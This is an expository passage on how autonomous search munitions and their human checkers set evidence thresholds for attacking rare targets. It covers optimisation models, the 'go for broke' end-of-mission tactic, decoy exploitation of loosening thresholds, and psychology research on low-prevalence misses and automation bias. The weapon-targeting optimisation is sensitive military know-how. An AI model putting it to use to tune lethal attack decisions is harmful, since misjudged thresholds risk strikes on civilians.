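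Independence matters even more when a system uses further looks to confirm an alarm. The earlier system had a hit rate of 93%, a false alarm probability of 7% and one target per 1,000 objects. If its looks were independent, four alarms in a row on the same object would raise the probability of a target from 0.1% to 97%. But if one harmless object in 100 resembled a target so closely that it triggered an alarm every time, and the overall false alarm probability were still 7%, four alarms in a row would raise the probability of a target only to 7%. A hundred more looks would not help, because the lookalikes would keep triggering alarms.

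*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that a robot's detector gives strongly correlated outputs because it responds to shapes and surroundings that stay the same from one image to the next. Modelling all of those surroundings is often infeasible, so the paper treats each new observation as a mixture of an independent one and one that depends on earlier observations. Many models still ignore this correlation. Zhang, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception*, allow for both misses and false alarms but assume that all search results are independent.

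Misses can repeat in the same way, as in the search for the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Its two flight recorders had acoustic beacons, and two ships listened for them for 31 days but heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later worked out how much this should lower the probability that the wreck was in the areas the ships had covered. The ships would have had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon near their track if the beacons had survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they had survived or failed together. The analysts settled on 77%. Both beacons had apparently failed, so even though the wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, more ships listening there would also have heard nothing.

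The analysts had been more cautious about the first six days, when aircraft found no debris. They allowed a 70% chance that the entire search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, so no number of flights that found nothing could rule out a location.

In the valley example, suppose similarly that there is a 20% chance that a target, if present, is so well hidden that the system can never detect it. After six silent hours, the probability that a target is present is then 19% instead of 5%. The probability that an alarm is true, however, is 24% instead of 32%, because a hidden target never causes one. A commander could therefore have good reason both to think that a target is still in the valley and to distrust the next alarm.

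If a radar is switched off and its crew might turn it on at any time in the next week, six hours of silence are only weak evidence that it is absent. An alarm in the seventh hour would then be almost as credible as one in the first.

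## How the best threshold changes over a mission

A waiting munition can change its evidence threshold during its flight. Each hour without a detection can change the chance that the next alarm is true, and it also leaves less time to search. A munition that attacks a doubtful object in its first hour gives up all the later hours in which it might have found a real target, while one that attacks in its last minute gives up almost no search time. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out how these changes affect the best threshold.

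### The chance of reaching the target

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, modelled a munition that is lost when it attacks, whether the target is real or false. It sweeps 50 square kilometres for one target, recognises the target 80% of the time if it gets there, and destroys it in 80% of attacks. If the munition would attack one false target per 1,000 square kilometres, it succeeds on 62% of missions. Success falls to 50% at one per 100 square kilometres and to 13% at one per ten. Jacques called the rate of false target attacks the most critical factor in the success of such weapons and stressed that it depends on the terrain, since a Scud missile launcher in a desert has few lookalikes and a command van near a motorway junction has many.

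Kish and colleagues turned the threshold of their munition into something to optimise. In their first scenario, one target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, among false targets that follow a Poisson distribution. They looked for the threshold that would

maximise P(target attack), subject to P(false attack) ≤ cap

where a false attack is an attack on a false target. Each threshold gives one hit rate h, so they used h as the control variable. An ROC curve then fixes q, the chance that the munition accepts a false target it meets:

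q = h / (c − (c − 1)h)

The number c describes the quality of the sensor and software. Under the formula, the odds of accepting a false target are 1/c times the odds of accepting a real one. Kish and colleagues used c = 100, so a hit rate of 50% comes with a 1% chance of accepting each false target. A c of 100 is about as good as a d′ of 2.5 around the settings they found best.

Let N be the expected number of false targets in the area. If the munition could attack without destroying itself, it would make F = qN false attacks on average in a full sweep. With a constant threshold, the chance of attacking the target is

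P(target attack) = h × (1 − exp(−F)) / F

After a share s of the sweep, the munition has avoided every false target with probability exp(−Fs). The target is equally likely to lie at any s, and averaging exp(−Fs) over the whole sweep gives (1 − exp(−F)) / F. That fraction is the chance that the munition is still flying when it reaches the target, and h is the chance that it then recognises it. The other formula follows because a mission can end in only three ways:

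P(false attack) = 1 − P(target attack) − (1 − h) × exp(−F)

The last term is the chance of no attack, which requires the munition to reject the target and every false target.

With 25 expected false targets, the best constant hit rate is 0.723. At that rate, the munition reaches the target on 74% of missions. It attacks the target on 53.5% of missions, a false target on 31.8% and nothing on the rest. A higher hit rate would improve its chance of recognising the target when it reaches it, but it would reach the target on fewer missions.

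If the area doubles but the threshold and the density of false targets stay the same, and there is still only one real target, target attacks fall to about 41% of missions and false attacks rise to about 51%. The best threshold for the larger area is stricter, with a hit rate of about 0.64, and gives target attacks in roughly 43% of missions and false attacks in roughly 42%. This recovers little of the lost success but prevents about nine false attacks in every 100 missions.

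Capping false attacks at 20% lowers the best hit rate to 0.563 and target attacks to 48.3%. Per 100 missions, this means about five fewer attacks on the target and about 12 fewer on false targets. The cap is worthwhile unless attacking the target does at least 2.3 times as much good as a false attack does harm.

### Letting the threshold vary

Kish and colleagues then let the threshold change during the flight and compared the results with the best constant setting in three scenarios.

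| Where the targets are | Best constant hit rate | Target attacks | False attacks | Target attacks under a cap | Gain from varying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, equally likely anywhere | 0.723 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 48.3% (cap of 20%) | At most 3.4% |
| Several targets, scattered at random | 0.513 | 79.3% | 16.1% | 71.1% (cap of 10%) | At most 3.6% |
| One target, probably near a known point | 0.788 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 5.7% (cap of 20%) | Large under a cap below 38.5% |

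The drop to 5.7% comes from searching too far. The munition spirals outward from the target's reported position to ten standard deviations of the position error, covering a circle that contains about 393 false targets on average. The inner part, out to two standard deviations, has an 86% chance of containing the target and contains only about 16 false targets. A constant threshold that keeps false attacks under 20% across the whole circle must be so strict that the munition misses 94% of the targets it meets. Because of this, lowering the cap on false attacks from 39% to 38% would cut target attacks from 61.5% to about 13%.

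The best varying threshold in effect switches the sensor off partway through the mission, and does so earlier when the cap is tighter. Most of the benefit comes from stopping early. If the munition keeps a constant hit rate of 0.72 and ends its search at two standard deviations, the same formulas give target attacks on about 55% of missions, with false attacks still at 20%. A planner could get that result by limiting the search radius.

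When the target could be anywhere, there is no such natural place to stop. Without a cap, the best hit rate then rises throughout the flight. The equations of Kish and colleagues give this schedule for 25 expected false targets:

| Share of sweep completed | Hit rate | Chance of accepting each false target | Lowest probability of a target that triggers an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 1.7% | 36% |
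| 50% | 72% | 2.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 87% | 6% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 20% | 3% |

The posterior threshold hardly changes in the first half of the sweep and then falls steeply. Compared with the best constant threshold, this schedule raises target attacks from 53.5% to about 55%, but it also raises false attacks from 31.8% to about 34.6%. Each extra target attack comes with about 1.7 extra false attacks. Kish and colleagues doubted that gains of a few per cent would always justify the added complexity, and the extra false attacks are a stronger reason to keep the threshold constant.

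### Going for broke

Kish and colleagues called the loosening at the end a "go for broke" tactic. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a master's thesis at the same institute, gives the reasoning behind it: "an unused munition is a wasted munition". Rosario also derived the moment at which the best hit rate reaches 100% and the munition attacks whatever it meets. As a share of the sweep, it is

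1 − ln(c / (c − 1)) / N

With c = 100 and 25 expected false targets, this happens in the last 0.04% of the sweep, or the last 13 seconds of a nine-hour search. With a very poor sensor, c = 2, it would be the last 15 minutes. Rosario pointed out that this is perverse, because attacking everything is least justified for a munition that can barely distinguish targets from false targets.

The behaviour occurs because the uncapped model gives credit for attacking targets and applies no penalty for a false attack beyond the loss of the munition. Near the end of the flight, the munition has no further use, so attacking something that is probably a bus carries no penalty in the model and has a small chance of hitting a tank. Rosario acknowledged that a false target could be a hospital, and relied on the cap to prevent such attacks.

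The tactic also assumes that an unused munition is worthless, which is true if it destroys itself when it runs out of fuel. If a crew could land it and launch it again the next day, it would still have value at the end of the flight, and that would be a reason not to attack a doubtful object even in the last minute.

### A rule for attacking or continuing

A more general rule puts a price on the false attack itself. Let V be the value of a true attack, C the cost of a false one, and W the value of continuing to search. W is the average result of the rest of the mission if the munition passes over the present object, counting the chance of both true and false attacks later on. If the object is a target with probability P, attacking is worth P × V − (1 − P) × C, and it ends the search. Passing is worth W. The munition should therefore attack only if

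P ≥ (C + W) / (V + C)

With V = 1 and C = 10, the posterior threshold is 0.945 when W, the value of the remaining search, is 0.4. The threshold falls as W falls, but when W reaches zero it is still 0.909, or C / (V + C). This floor is the same as the threshold for a single look, because a munition with no search left has only one decision to make. The end of the mission can remove the reason to wait for a better target, but a false attack is still just as harmful. Going for broke is the special case in which C is zero, so the floor is also zero.

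The formula needs a small correction when the area holds exactly one target. If the system passes over that target, it has nothing left to find, so W counts only if the object is false. The threshold becomes (C + W) / (V + C + W), and the floor stays the same. The last column of the schedule above uses this version with C set to zero.

A cap on false attacks acts like a penalty C for each one. In the charts of Kish and colleagues, tighter caps flatten the best schedule until the threshold is almost constant. In the scenario with several scattered targets, the best hit rate without a cap rises from about 35% at the start to 100% at the end. With a penalty three times the gain from a true attack, which has about the same effect as a cap of 10% or 11%, the hit rate rises only from about 24% to 46%. The schedule is flatter because the penalty keeps the final threshold well above zero. The penalty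 also lowers W at the start, because a search that may end in a false attack is worth less.

If a false attack is bad enough, the munition should not attack at all. On the ROC curve that Kish and colleagues used, the likelihood ratio never exceeds c, so a sensor reading can raise the odds of a target at most a hundredfold. False targets are ten times as common as targets in that scenario, so the odds can never exceed ten to one. If a false attack is more than ten times as bad as a true attack is good, no reading can justify an attack at any point in the mission. A sensor whose scores followed bell curves could in principle give stronger evidence, but only at extreme scores that are hard to test.

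### The deadline against the empty search

As the end of the mission approaches, W falls, and the munition can act on a lower probability. If the ground may be empty, a search that detects nothing raises the evidence threshold, because it makes a target less likely to be present.

Suppose the valley has a 50% chance of holding a target, which the system would detect at a rate of 0.5 times an hour if it were there. Suppose also that V is 1 and W falls from 0.4 at launch to zero at the end of the mission. The table shows how far the posterior threshold falls for different costs of a false attack, and how long the system has to search without a detection before the lower chance that the valley holds a target cancels the effect. For simplicity, the table assumes that changing the threshold doesn't affect the detection rate.

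| Cost of a false attack (C) | Posterior threshold at launch | Posterior threshold at the end | Silence that cancels the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | No length is enough |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 94.5% | 90.9% | 1.8 hours |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 1.7 hours |

When C is 10, the required odds of a target fall from about 17 to 10 as the mission nears its end, a factor of 1.7. But over nine silent hours, the valley becomes about 45 times less likely to hold a target, so an object seen at the end needs evidence about 26 times as strong as one seen at the start. On a one-hour mission, the deadline would have the larger effect, and the munition could accept slightly weaker evidence at the end.

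If the objective doesn't penalize false attacks, the best threshold always drops close to its minimum in the last moments of the mission. A munition that had searched the valley for nine hours without a detection would attack almost anything in its final seconds, even if there was only a 1% chance that a target was there. This objective is a poor choice for long waits because it makes the munition least selective when its alarms are least likely to be true.

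Silence and the deadline do not conflict in some searches. If targets and false targets keep arriving at constant rates, only the deadline matters, so the evidence threshold should fall a little. In a single sweep for one target that is certainly present, silence and the deadline are both reasons to lower the threshold, as in the schedule of Kish and colleagues. A weapon that circles over ground that may be empty should instead raise its threshold on all but short flights, provided that a false attack has serious consequences. A schedule copied from the single-sweep model would wrongly lower it.

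### The weapon operating characteristic

An ROC curve describes decisions about single objects, but a commander needs to know how whole missions are likely to end. Rosario therefore plotted the highest achievable chance of attacking the target against the highest chance of a false attack that the commander would allow, and called the result the weapon operating characteristic. It combines the sensor's ROC curve with the number of false targets in the area, so a munition's curve varies from area to area.

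For one target among 25 expected false ones, with c = 100 and a constant threshold, the equations give these points:

| Highest allowed chance of a false attack | Highest chance of attacking the target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 32% or more | 53.5% |

If a commander would tolerate a false attack on only one mission in 100, the munition would fail to attack its target on 96 of those missions. When the sensor in this example is set to detect 50% of real targets, it mistakes only 1% of false targets for real ones, but the munition has to pass 25 false targets, and each is another chance for a false attack.

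Rosario suggested that a force could set a minimum for the ratio of c to the expected number of false targets, and gave four as an example, which is also the ratio in the table. This ratio equals the highest odds of being a target that any object can reach at the start of the sweep, because the odds before the look are one to 25 and the evidence can multiply them by at most 100. The most convincing first object therefore has only an 80% chance of being the target. Someone who wanted 90% certainty from the start would need a ratio of at least nine.

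All these results require an estimate of the number of false targets, which Rosario expected military intelligence to supply. If the estimate is uncertain, Rosario advises choosing a high one, because the cap then still holds if the true number is lower. For example, a constant threshold set for 25 false targets and a 20% cap would produce false attacks on about 11% of missions if the true average were half as high, and on about 35% if it were twice as high. Counting enemy vehicles is not enough to estimate the number, because most false targets may be civilian vehicles, rocks or buildings that nobody has listed.

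Two other theses at the institute checked parts of the theory, according to Rosario. Simulated munitions attacked their targets about as often as the formulas predicted. A remote-controlled car with a camera searched for coloured shapes, and its classifications at different thresholds gave an estimate of c. The simulation is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it scattered its false targets the way the theory assumes. Neither check can show how many objects in a real landscape would fool a real sensor, or whether the ROC curve has the assumed shape.

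### More than one weapon

Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, extended the work to vehicles with several or unlimited warheads and let both the threshold and the rate at which they cover ground vary. Each attack uses up one weapon but doesn't end the search. In the rule for attacking or continuing, W is therefore replaced by the value of continuing with all the remaining weapons minus the value of continuing with one fewer. This difference is smaller when weapons are plentiful. With unlimited weapons it is zero, so the vehicle should use the floor, C / (V + C), from the start. A large stock of cheap weapons therefore lowers the best threshold, as an approaching deadline does.

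The idea is older than autonomous munitions. In *Decision rules for attacking targets of opportunity*, Mastran and Thomas (1973) considered a force that finds targets seemingly at random and loses them unless it attacks at once. They derived the minimum value a target must have to be worth attacking, given that a better one might appear later.

*Optimal Sequential Resource Allocation under Error-prone Success Assessment* (Kalyanam, Pachter and Casbeer, 2018) studies a similar choice for an attacker who meets a known series of targets and receives unreliable reports of whether each shot worked. The attacker should fire only if the shot's expected gain is at least what the weapon would add if saved for later. Suppose each weapon has an 80% chance of destroying its target and one more target, worth 1, is still to come. An attacker with one weapon should fire now only at a target worth at least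 1. With two weapons, the minimum falls to 0.2, because a second weapon saved for the last target would matter only if the first one failed to destroy it.

Their proof that the minimum falls as weapons become more plentiful requires weapons that are effective enough given the accuracy of the damage reports. For example, if a surviving target is reported as "not destroyed" 90% of the time and a destroyed target is reported the same way 30% of the time, each shot must have at least a two-thirds chance of success. They also note earlier findings that the pattern may not hold when searching has a cost or the attacker can restock.

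In *A Sequential Partial Information Bomber-Defender Shooting Problem* (Kalyanam, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020), surviving targets can shoot back. If they always do, the bomber's minimum falls as fewer targets remain or more weapons are left, which is the same end-of-mission effect. If survivors sometimes hold their fire, the bomber cannot tell whether a silent target has been destroyed, and a counterexample shows that the simple rule is no longer optimal.

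In both of these models every object on the route is a real target, so setting a low minimum can waste a weapon but cannot lead to a strike on a bystander. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Lange, Atkinson and Kress, 2016) models a problem closer to the waiting munition's. A searcher receives unreliable intelligence about where a target is and can act on it at any time. Acting too early may mean engaging the wrong place. Waiting too long may let the target escape or carry out an attack, so the value of continuing can fall long before the searcher runs out of fuel.

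An opponent may also choose that deadline. In *A Duel Involving False Targets*, an attacker picks when to strike a defender who has few weapons and may waste them on false targets, and can change the timing as the defender's stock runs down. An enemy could similarly exploit a threshold that loosens on a fixed schedule. If it could estimate a munition's remaining endurance, it could save its decoys for the end of the flight.

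## Experiments on people searching for rare targets

People change their detection thresholds as targets become rarer, often without meaning to, whereas a machine's threshold changes only if its designer programs it to. Psychologists have measured the size of this change in people, and their results apply to any waiting system in which a person watches the camera feed or has to confirm the alarms.

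*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, reports the best-known experiment. Volunteers looked for targets in artificial images that somewhat resembled X-rays of baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the effect in searches of mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and road scenes.

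### Do people overlook rare targets or answer too fast?

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who repeatedly answer "no target" give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), proposed that people often notice the target but press the "no target" key out of habit before they can stop themselves.

To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, in displays of up to 18 blurred grey pictures. A tool appeared in 50% of the displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half the participants had a key that reversed their previous answer. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the average hit and false alarm rates of the group without that key.

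| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | False alarm probability | d′ | Tools missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 10% |

Before their corrections, the people with the key had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they had noticed many of those tools a moment too late. The other group also seemed to know about some of its mistakes, since its members slowed down after missing a rare tool even though nobody told them about the miss.

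Fleck and Mitroff's data are not enough to support their conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Even with the correction key, misses rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, and ten people are too few to show whether that rise was real or due to chance.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later offered a correction key to people searching realistic X-ray images of baggage, and the low-prevalence effect remained. One likely reason is that people can't correct a miss they never notice, and a gun in a cluttered bag is much harder to recognise than a hammer among toys. Wolfe and colleagues had tried giving people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but the miss rate stayed fairly high. Hasty key presses therefore explain part of the effect in quick, simple searches, but not all of it.

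For the operator of an armed drone, a correction key would help only with misses, because nobody can reverse a strike.

### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

The table shows the same d′ in all three blocks, so the participants distinguished tools from other objects equally well throughout, but they required more evidence before reporting a tool when tools were rarer. Their criterion rose from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average score of a harmless display. The likelihood-ratio rule would have raised it slightly more if misses and false alarms were weighted equally.

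The stricter criterion reduced the total number of errors. In 1,000 displays, 20 of which contained a tool, the average participant made about six misses and 0.6 false alarms. The same person would have made two misses and about seven false alarms with the hit rate and false alarm probability of the 50% block. The change was an improvement unless a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss would be that much worse in a search for bombs or tumours, and Fleck and Mitroff had told their participants to treat the task like airport security. The same change could be desirable for a weapon that may strike the wrong vehicle.

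In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argued that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before they call an object a target and how long they search before giving up. A person can miss a gun by looking at it and rejecting it, or by ending the search before looking at it.

In Wolfe and Van Wert's first experiment, 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. People made more false alarms and took much longer to give the rare "no target" answer, but their "target" answers were no faster. If the low-prevalence effect were only a habit of giving the usual answer quickly and carelessly, those "target" answers should have been faster. In the second experiment, the prevalence varied smoothly between 100% and zero. The criterion and the time people took to say "no target" changed with the prevalence, while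 d′ and the time they took to find a target did not.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, and d′ did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

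The evidence for earlier quitting is more mixed. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people turned virtual cubes around to look for a letter T attached to one side. They missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, but showed no sign of giving up sooner. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied continuous watching, as with a live video feed, where the search never finishes. They attribute the extra misses at low prevalence to activation thresholds, roughly how strongly an object has to stand out before the watcher responds to it.

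People's attention also drifts while they search. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often the minds of 60 people wandered during searches at 10% and 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling an operator to accept weaker evidence would recover only some of the missed targets, because the operator was not paying attention when the others appeared.

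### Ultra-rare targets

Most laboratory studies of rare targets use a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few go below 1%, because a rarer target would require thousands of trials per person. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for forbidden items.

The game had 78 kinds of forbidden item, and its players supplied about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds of item appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time. The relationship between frequency and detection was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about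 the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in detection between items.

These data come from a commercial game, not from an experiment that chose the rare items at random. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. But an operator looking for an unfamiliar missile launcher has the same difficulty, so the result is still relevant.

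A base rate of one target per 1,000 objects, as in the earlier examples, is in the ultra-rare range. The frequency of each type of target also matters. If an operator is looking for several kinds of vehicle, the rarest kind may be hard to find even when the others appear regularly.

Extra practice during a search can help people find rare targets, but perhaps only the targets they practise on. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, inserted trials with known targets into a search and then told people whether they had answered correctly. People missed fewer rare targets as a result. When they searched for two letters, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the inserted trials. Eye tracking suggested that the trials drew people's attention towards the features of the practised letter and left the criterion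 unchanged. This is an advantage when false alarms are harmful, because a looser criterion would produce more of them.

### When people widen the category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. The other students, for whom blue dots stayed as common as before, did not.

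The effect persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. Other participants judged whether each of 800 faces looked threatening, or whether each of 240 research proposals was ethical. People began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals when unethical ones became rare.

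This change would be dangerous in an operator who confirms attacks. After hours of looking at ordinary traffic, the operator might accept as a target a lorry that would have looked harmless at the start of the shift. When targets are rare, the likelihood-ratio rule requires the opposite change.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They showed people coloured dots, lowered the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed the answers of 51 people. When people learned after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. In both cases d′ stayed about the same. A pilot experiment suggested that the shift with feedback was about twice as large as the opposite shift without it.

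Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can observe about their own performance. Someone who gets no feedback may notice a long run of "no" answers, suspect that they have missed some targets, and start saying "yes" more readily. Someone who gets feedback learns that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more careful about saying "yes".

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference study, extended the comparison to a visual search for a letter T among Ls, at 80% and 20% prevalence. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often and gave up sooner. The 98 people who received no feedback did not reliably miss rare targets more often, but they made more false alarms. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and a prevalence of 20% is far higher than a waiting system would usually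 encounter.

In more realistic tasks, the widening is weak or absent. The table's skin lesion results come from *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), and its blood cell results come from *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), which tested experts and novices. Caruso and colleagues summarise the blood cell results and a similar study of road hazards.

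| What people looked for | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots among purple | Stricter criterion | Looser criterion |
| Letter T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms |
| Dangerous skin lesions | Stricter criterion | No clear shift |
| Cancerous blood cells | Stricter criterion | No clear shift |
| Road hazards | More misses | No clear shift |

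Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed tools three times as often when tools were rare. But they told participants before every 200 displays whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. The miss rate may therefore depend on whether people know that targets are rare, and feedback is one way they can find out.

Levari's students are a difficulty for this idea, since some of them knew that blue dots would become rarer and still widened the category. But there is no correct answer to whether an in-between dot is blue, as there is to whether a picture shows a hammer. Widening seems most likely when the category is vague. "Suspicious vehicle" and "hostile behaviour" are vague in much the same way as "blue", while "tank" is fairly definite, at least in a clear image.

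Operators in the field rarely learn whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) points out that people who check identity documents would not be needed if the truth about each decision were already known. The feedback operators do get tends to cover false alarms more than misses, because a strike on a bus may come to light, while a launcher they passed over usually does not. This should make operators demand more evidence before they strike as time goes on, provided that someone investigates the strikes and tells them the results.

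People who search without feedback can keep their first expectations. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave two groups of students the same search task, in which every display contained one or two targets. They told one group to expect one or two targets and the other to expect "up to two". The second group found fewer targets, made fewer false alarms and stopped searching sooner, and the difference lasted for the whole experiment. When these students missed all the targets in a display, it looked empty to them, which confirmed their belief that some displays were empty. A briefing that describes an area as probably empty could have the same effect on a drone crew, even if the briefing is wrong.

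### Checking a machine's alarms

Psychologists name two behaviours that can lead a person who works with an alarm system into error. Compliance means acting on an alarm. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is there.

When most alarms are false, people respond to them more slowly and less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019). Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

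Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If 25% of alarms were true, they responded to about 25% of all alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, who should respond to every alarm if a 25% chance of a target is above the posterior threshold and to none if it is below. If a machine detects 93% of targets, a person who responds to a random quarter of its alarms will act on only 23% of the targets.

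Checkers can do much better if they can look at the evidence themselves. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners judged 534 X-ray images of bags with a simulated explosives detector, which drew a red frame around anything suspicious. The detector flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were true.

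The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the detector found only 75%. They also accepted far fewer of its false alarms than of its true ones. This is good evidence that trained people can add to what a machine detects, but it is weak evidence about the cry-wolf effect, because the share of alarms that were true was the same for everyone and very high. If one bag in 1,000 held a bomb, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be true. Huegli and colleagues expect false alarms to do more harm when bombs are rarer.

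It is still unclear how quickly compliance falls as alarms become less reliable. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people ignored warnings of road hazards both when the warnings were fairly reliable and when they were less so. Some earlier studies in driving simulators found that drivers responded less to a system with more false alarms, but others found little difference.

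In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), people looked for mines in sonar images, first without automatic target recognition software and then with versions that raised fewer or more false alarms. Half of the participants did not know that the false alarm rate had changed, but the change still significantly affected their responses. An engineer who adjusts a machine's threshold can therefore change the behaviour of the person checking it, even without telling them.

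### Wrong advice from a reliable machine

People can also trust a machine too much, accepting its output instead of checking it against other evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to overlook an event because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97%. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Operators have made the same mistake in war, and people have died as a result.

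*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes research in which people caught fewer of an automated aid's failures when the aid was more reliable. People using a fairly unreliable aid still caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand. Both novices and experts become complacent in this way.

Wolfe and Van Wert's 98% experiment suggests one reason. People who almost always see a target begin to report targets that aren't there. Someone checking a machine whose alarms are nearly all true is in a similar position, and after confirming 98 correct alarms may well confirm the next false one. Making alarms more reliable therefore strengthens automation bias, even as it weakens the cry-wolf effect. It can still reduce the number of wrong attacks, because there are fewer false alarms to confirm.

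A false alarm can make a person miss a real target even when the person rejects the alarm. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, some of the detector's false alarms marked a harmless object in a bag that also held a gun or a knife. Screeners who saw these alarms detected about 8% fewer knives than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. They recognised many of the alarms as wrong, but the red frame had apparently drawn their attention away from the rest of the bag. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students missed most of the knives when the machine pointed to the wrong place. A box around a vehicle on a drone operator's screen could also distract the operator from people standing nearby.

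### What carries over to machines

An algorithm with a fixed threshold isn't affected by boredom or mistaken key presses, and its criterion for identifying a tank doesn't change after six hours. If conditions are otherwise unchanged, its hit rate stays constant as targets become rarer, and only the share of its alarms that are true falls.

That share is also the base rate for the person who checks the alarms. The table pairs the earlier system, which has a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm probability of 7%, with a checker who performs like Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key.

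| | Half of objects are targets | One in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's hit rate | 93% | 93% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 93% | 1.3% |
| Checker's hit rate | At least 90% | About 69% |
| Hit rate of machine and checker together | At least 84% | About 64% |

The pair finds far fewer targets when they are rare. For 100,000 objects, the machine would raise about 7,100 alarms, and the checker would need nearly six hours to review them at three seconds each. A person who worked that long without a break would probably do worse than the table shows.

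The check would still leave only about four of the 7,000 false alarms, alongside 64 true ones, if the checker mistook harmless objects for targets as rarely as the participants did. But the participants were telling tools from toys, while the harmless objects a checker sees are all ones the machine has already misclassified as targets. If the checker accepted 10% of them, about 700 false alarms would remain, and more than nine in ten confirmed alarms would be wrong. A human check removes false alarms only to the extent that the person has better evidence than the machine or uses it better.

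People's shifting thresholds can also change the machine's threshold. A crew tired of false alarms may raise the evidence threshold or, like the crew of the American warship in 1987, switch the alarm off. If engineers retrained the software on operators' decisions, it would also learn from the operators' misses and false alarms. The machine would apply a threshold set in either way consistently, but that threshold would reflect its operators' habits rather than a calculation based on base rates and the consequences of errors.

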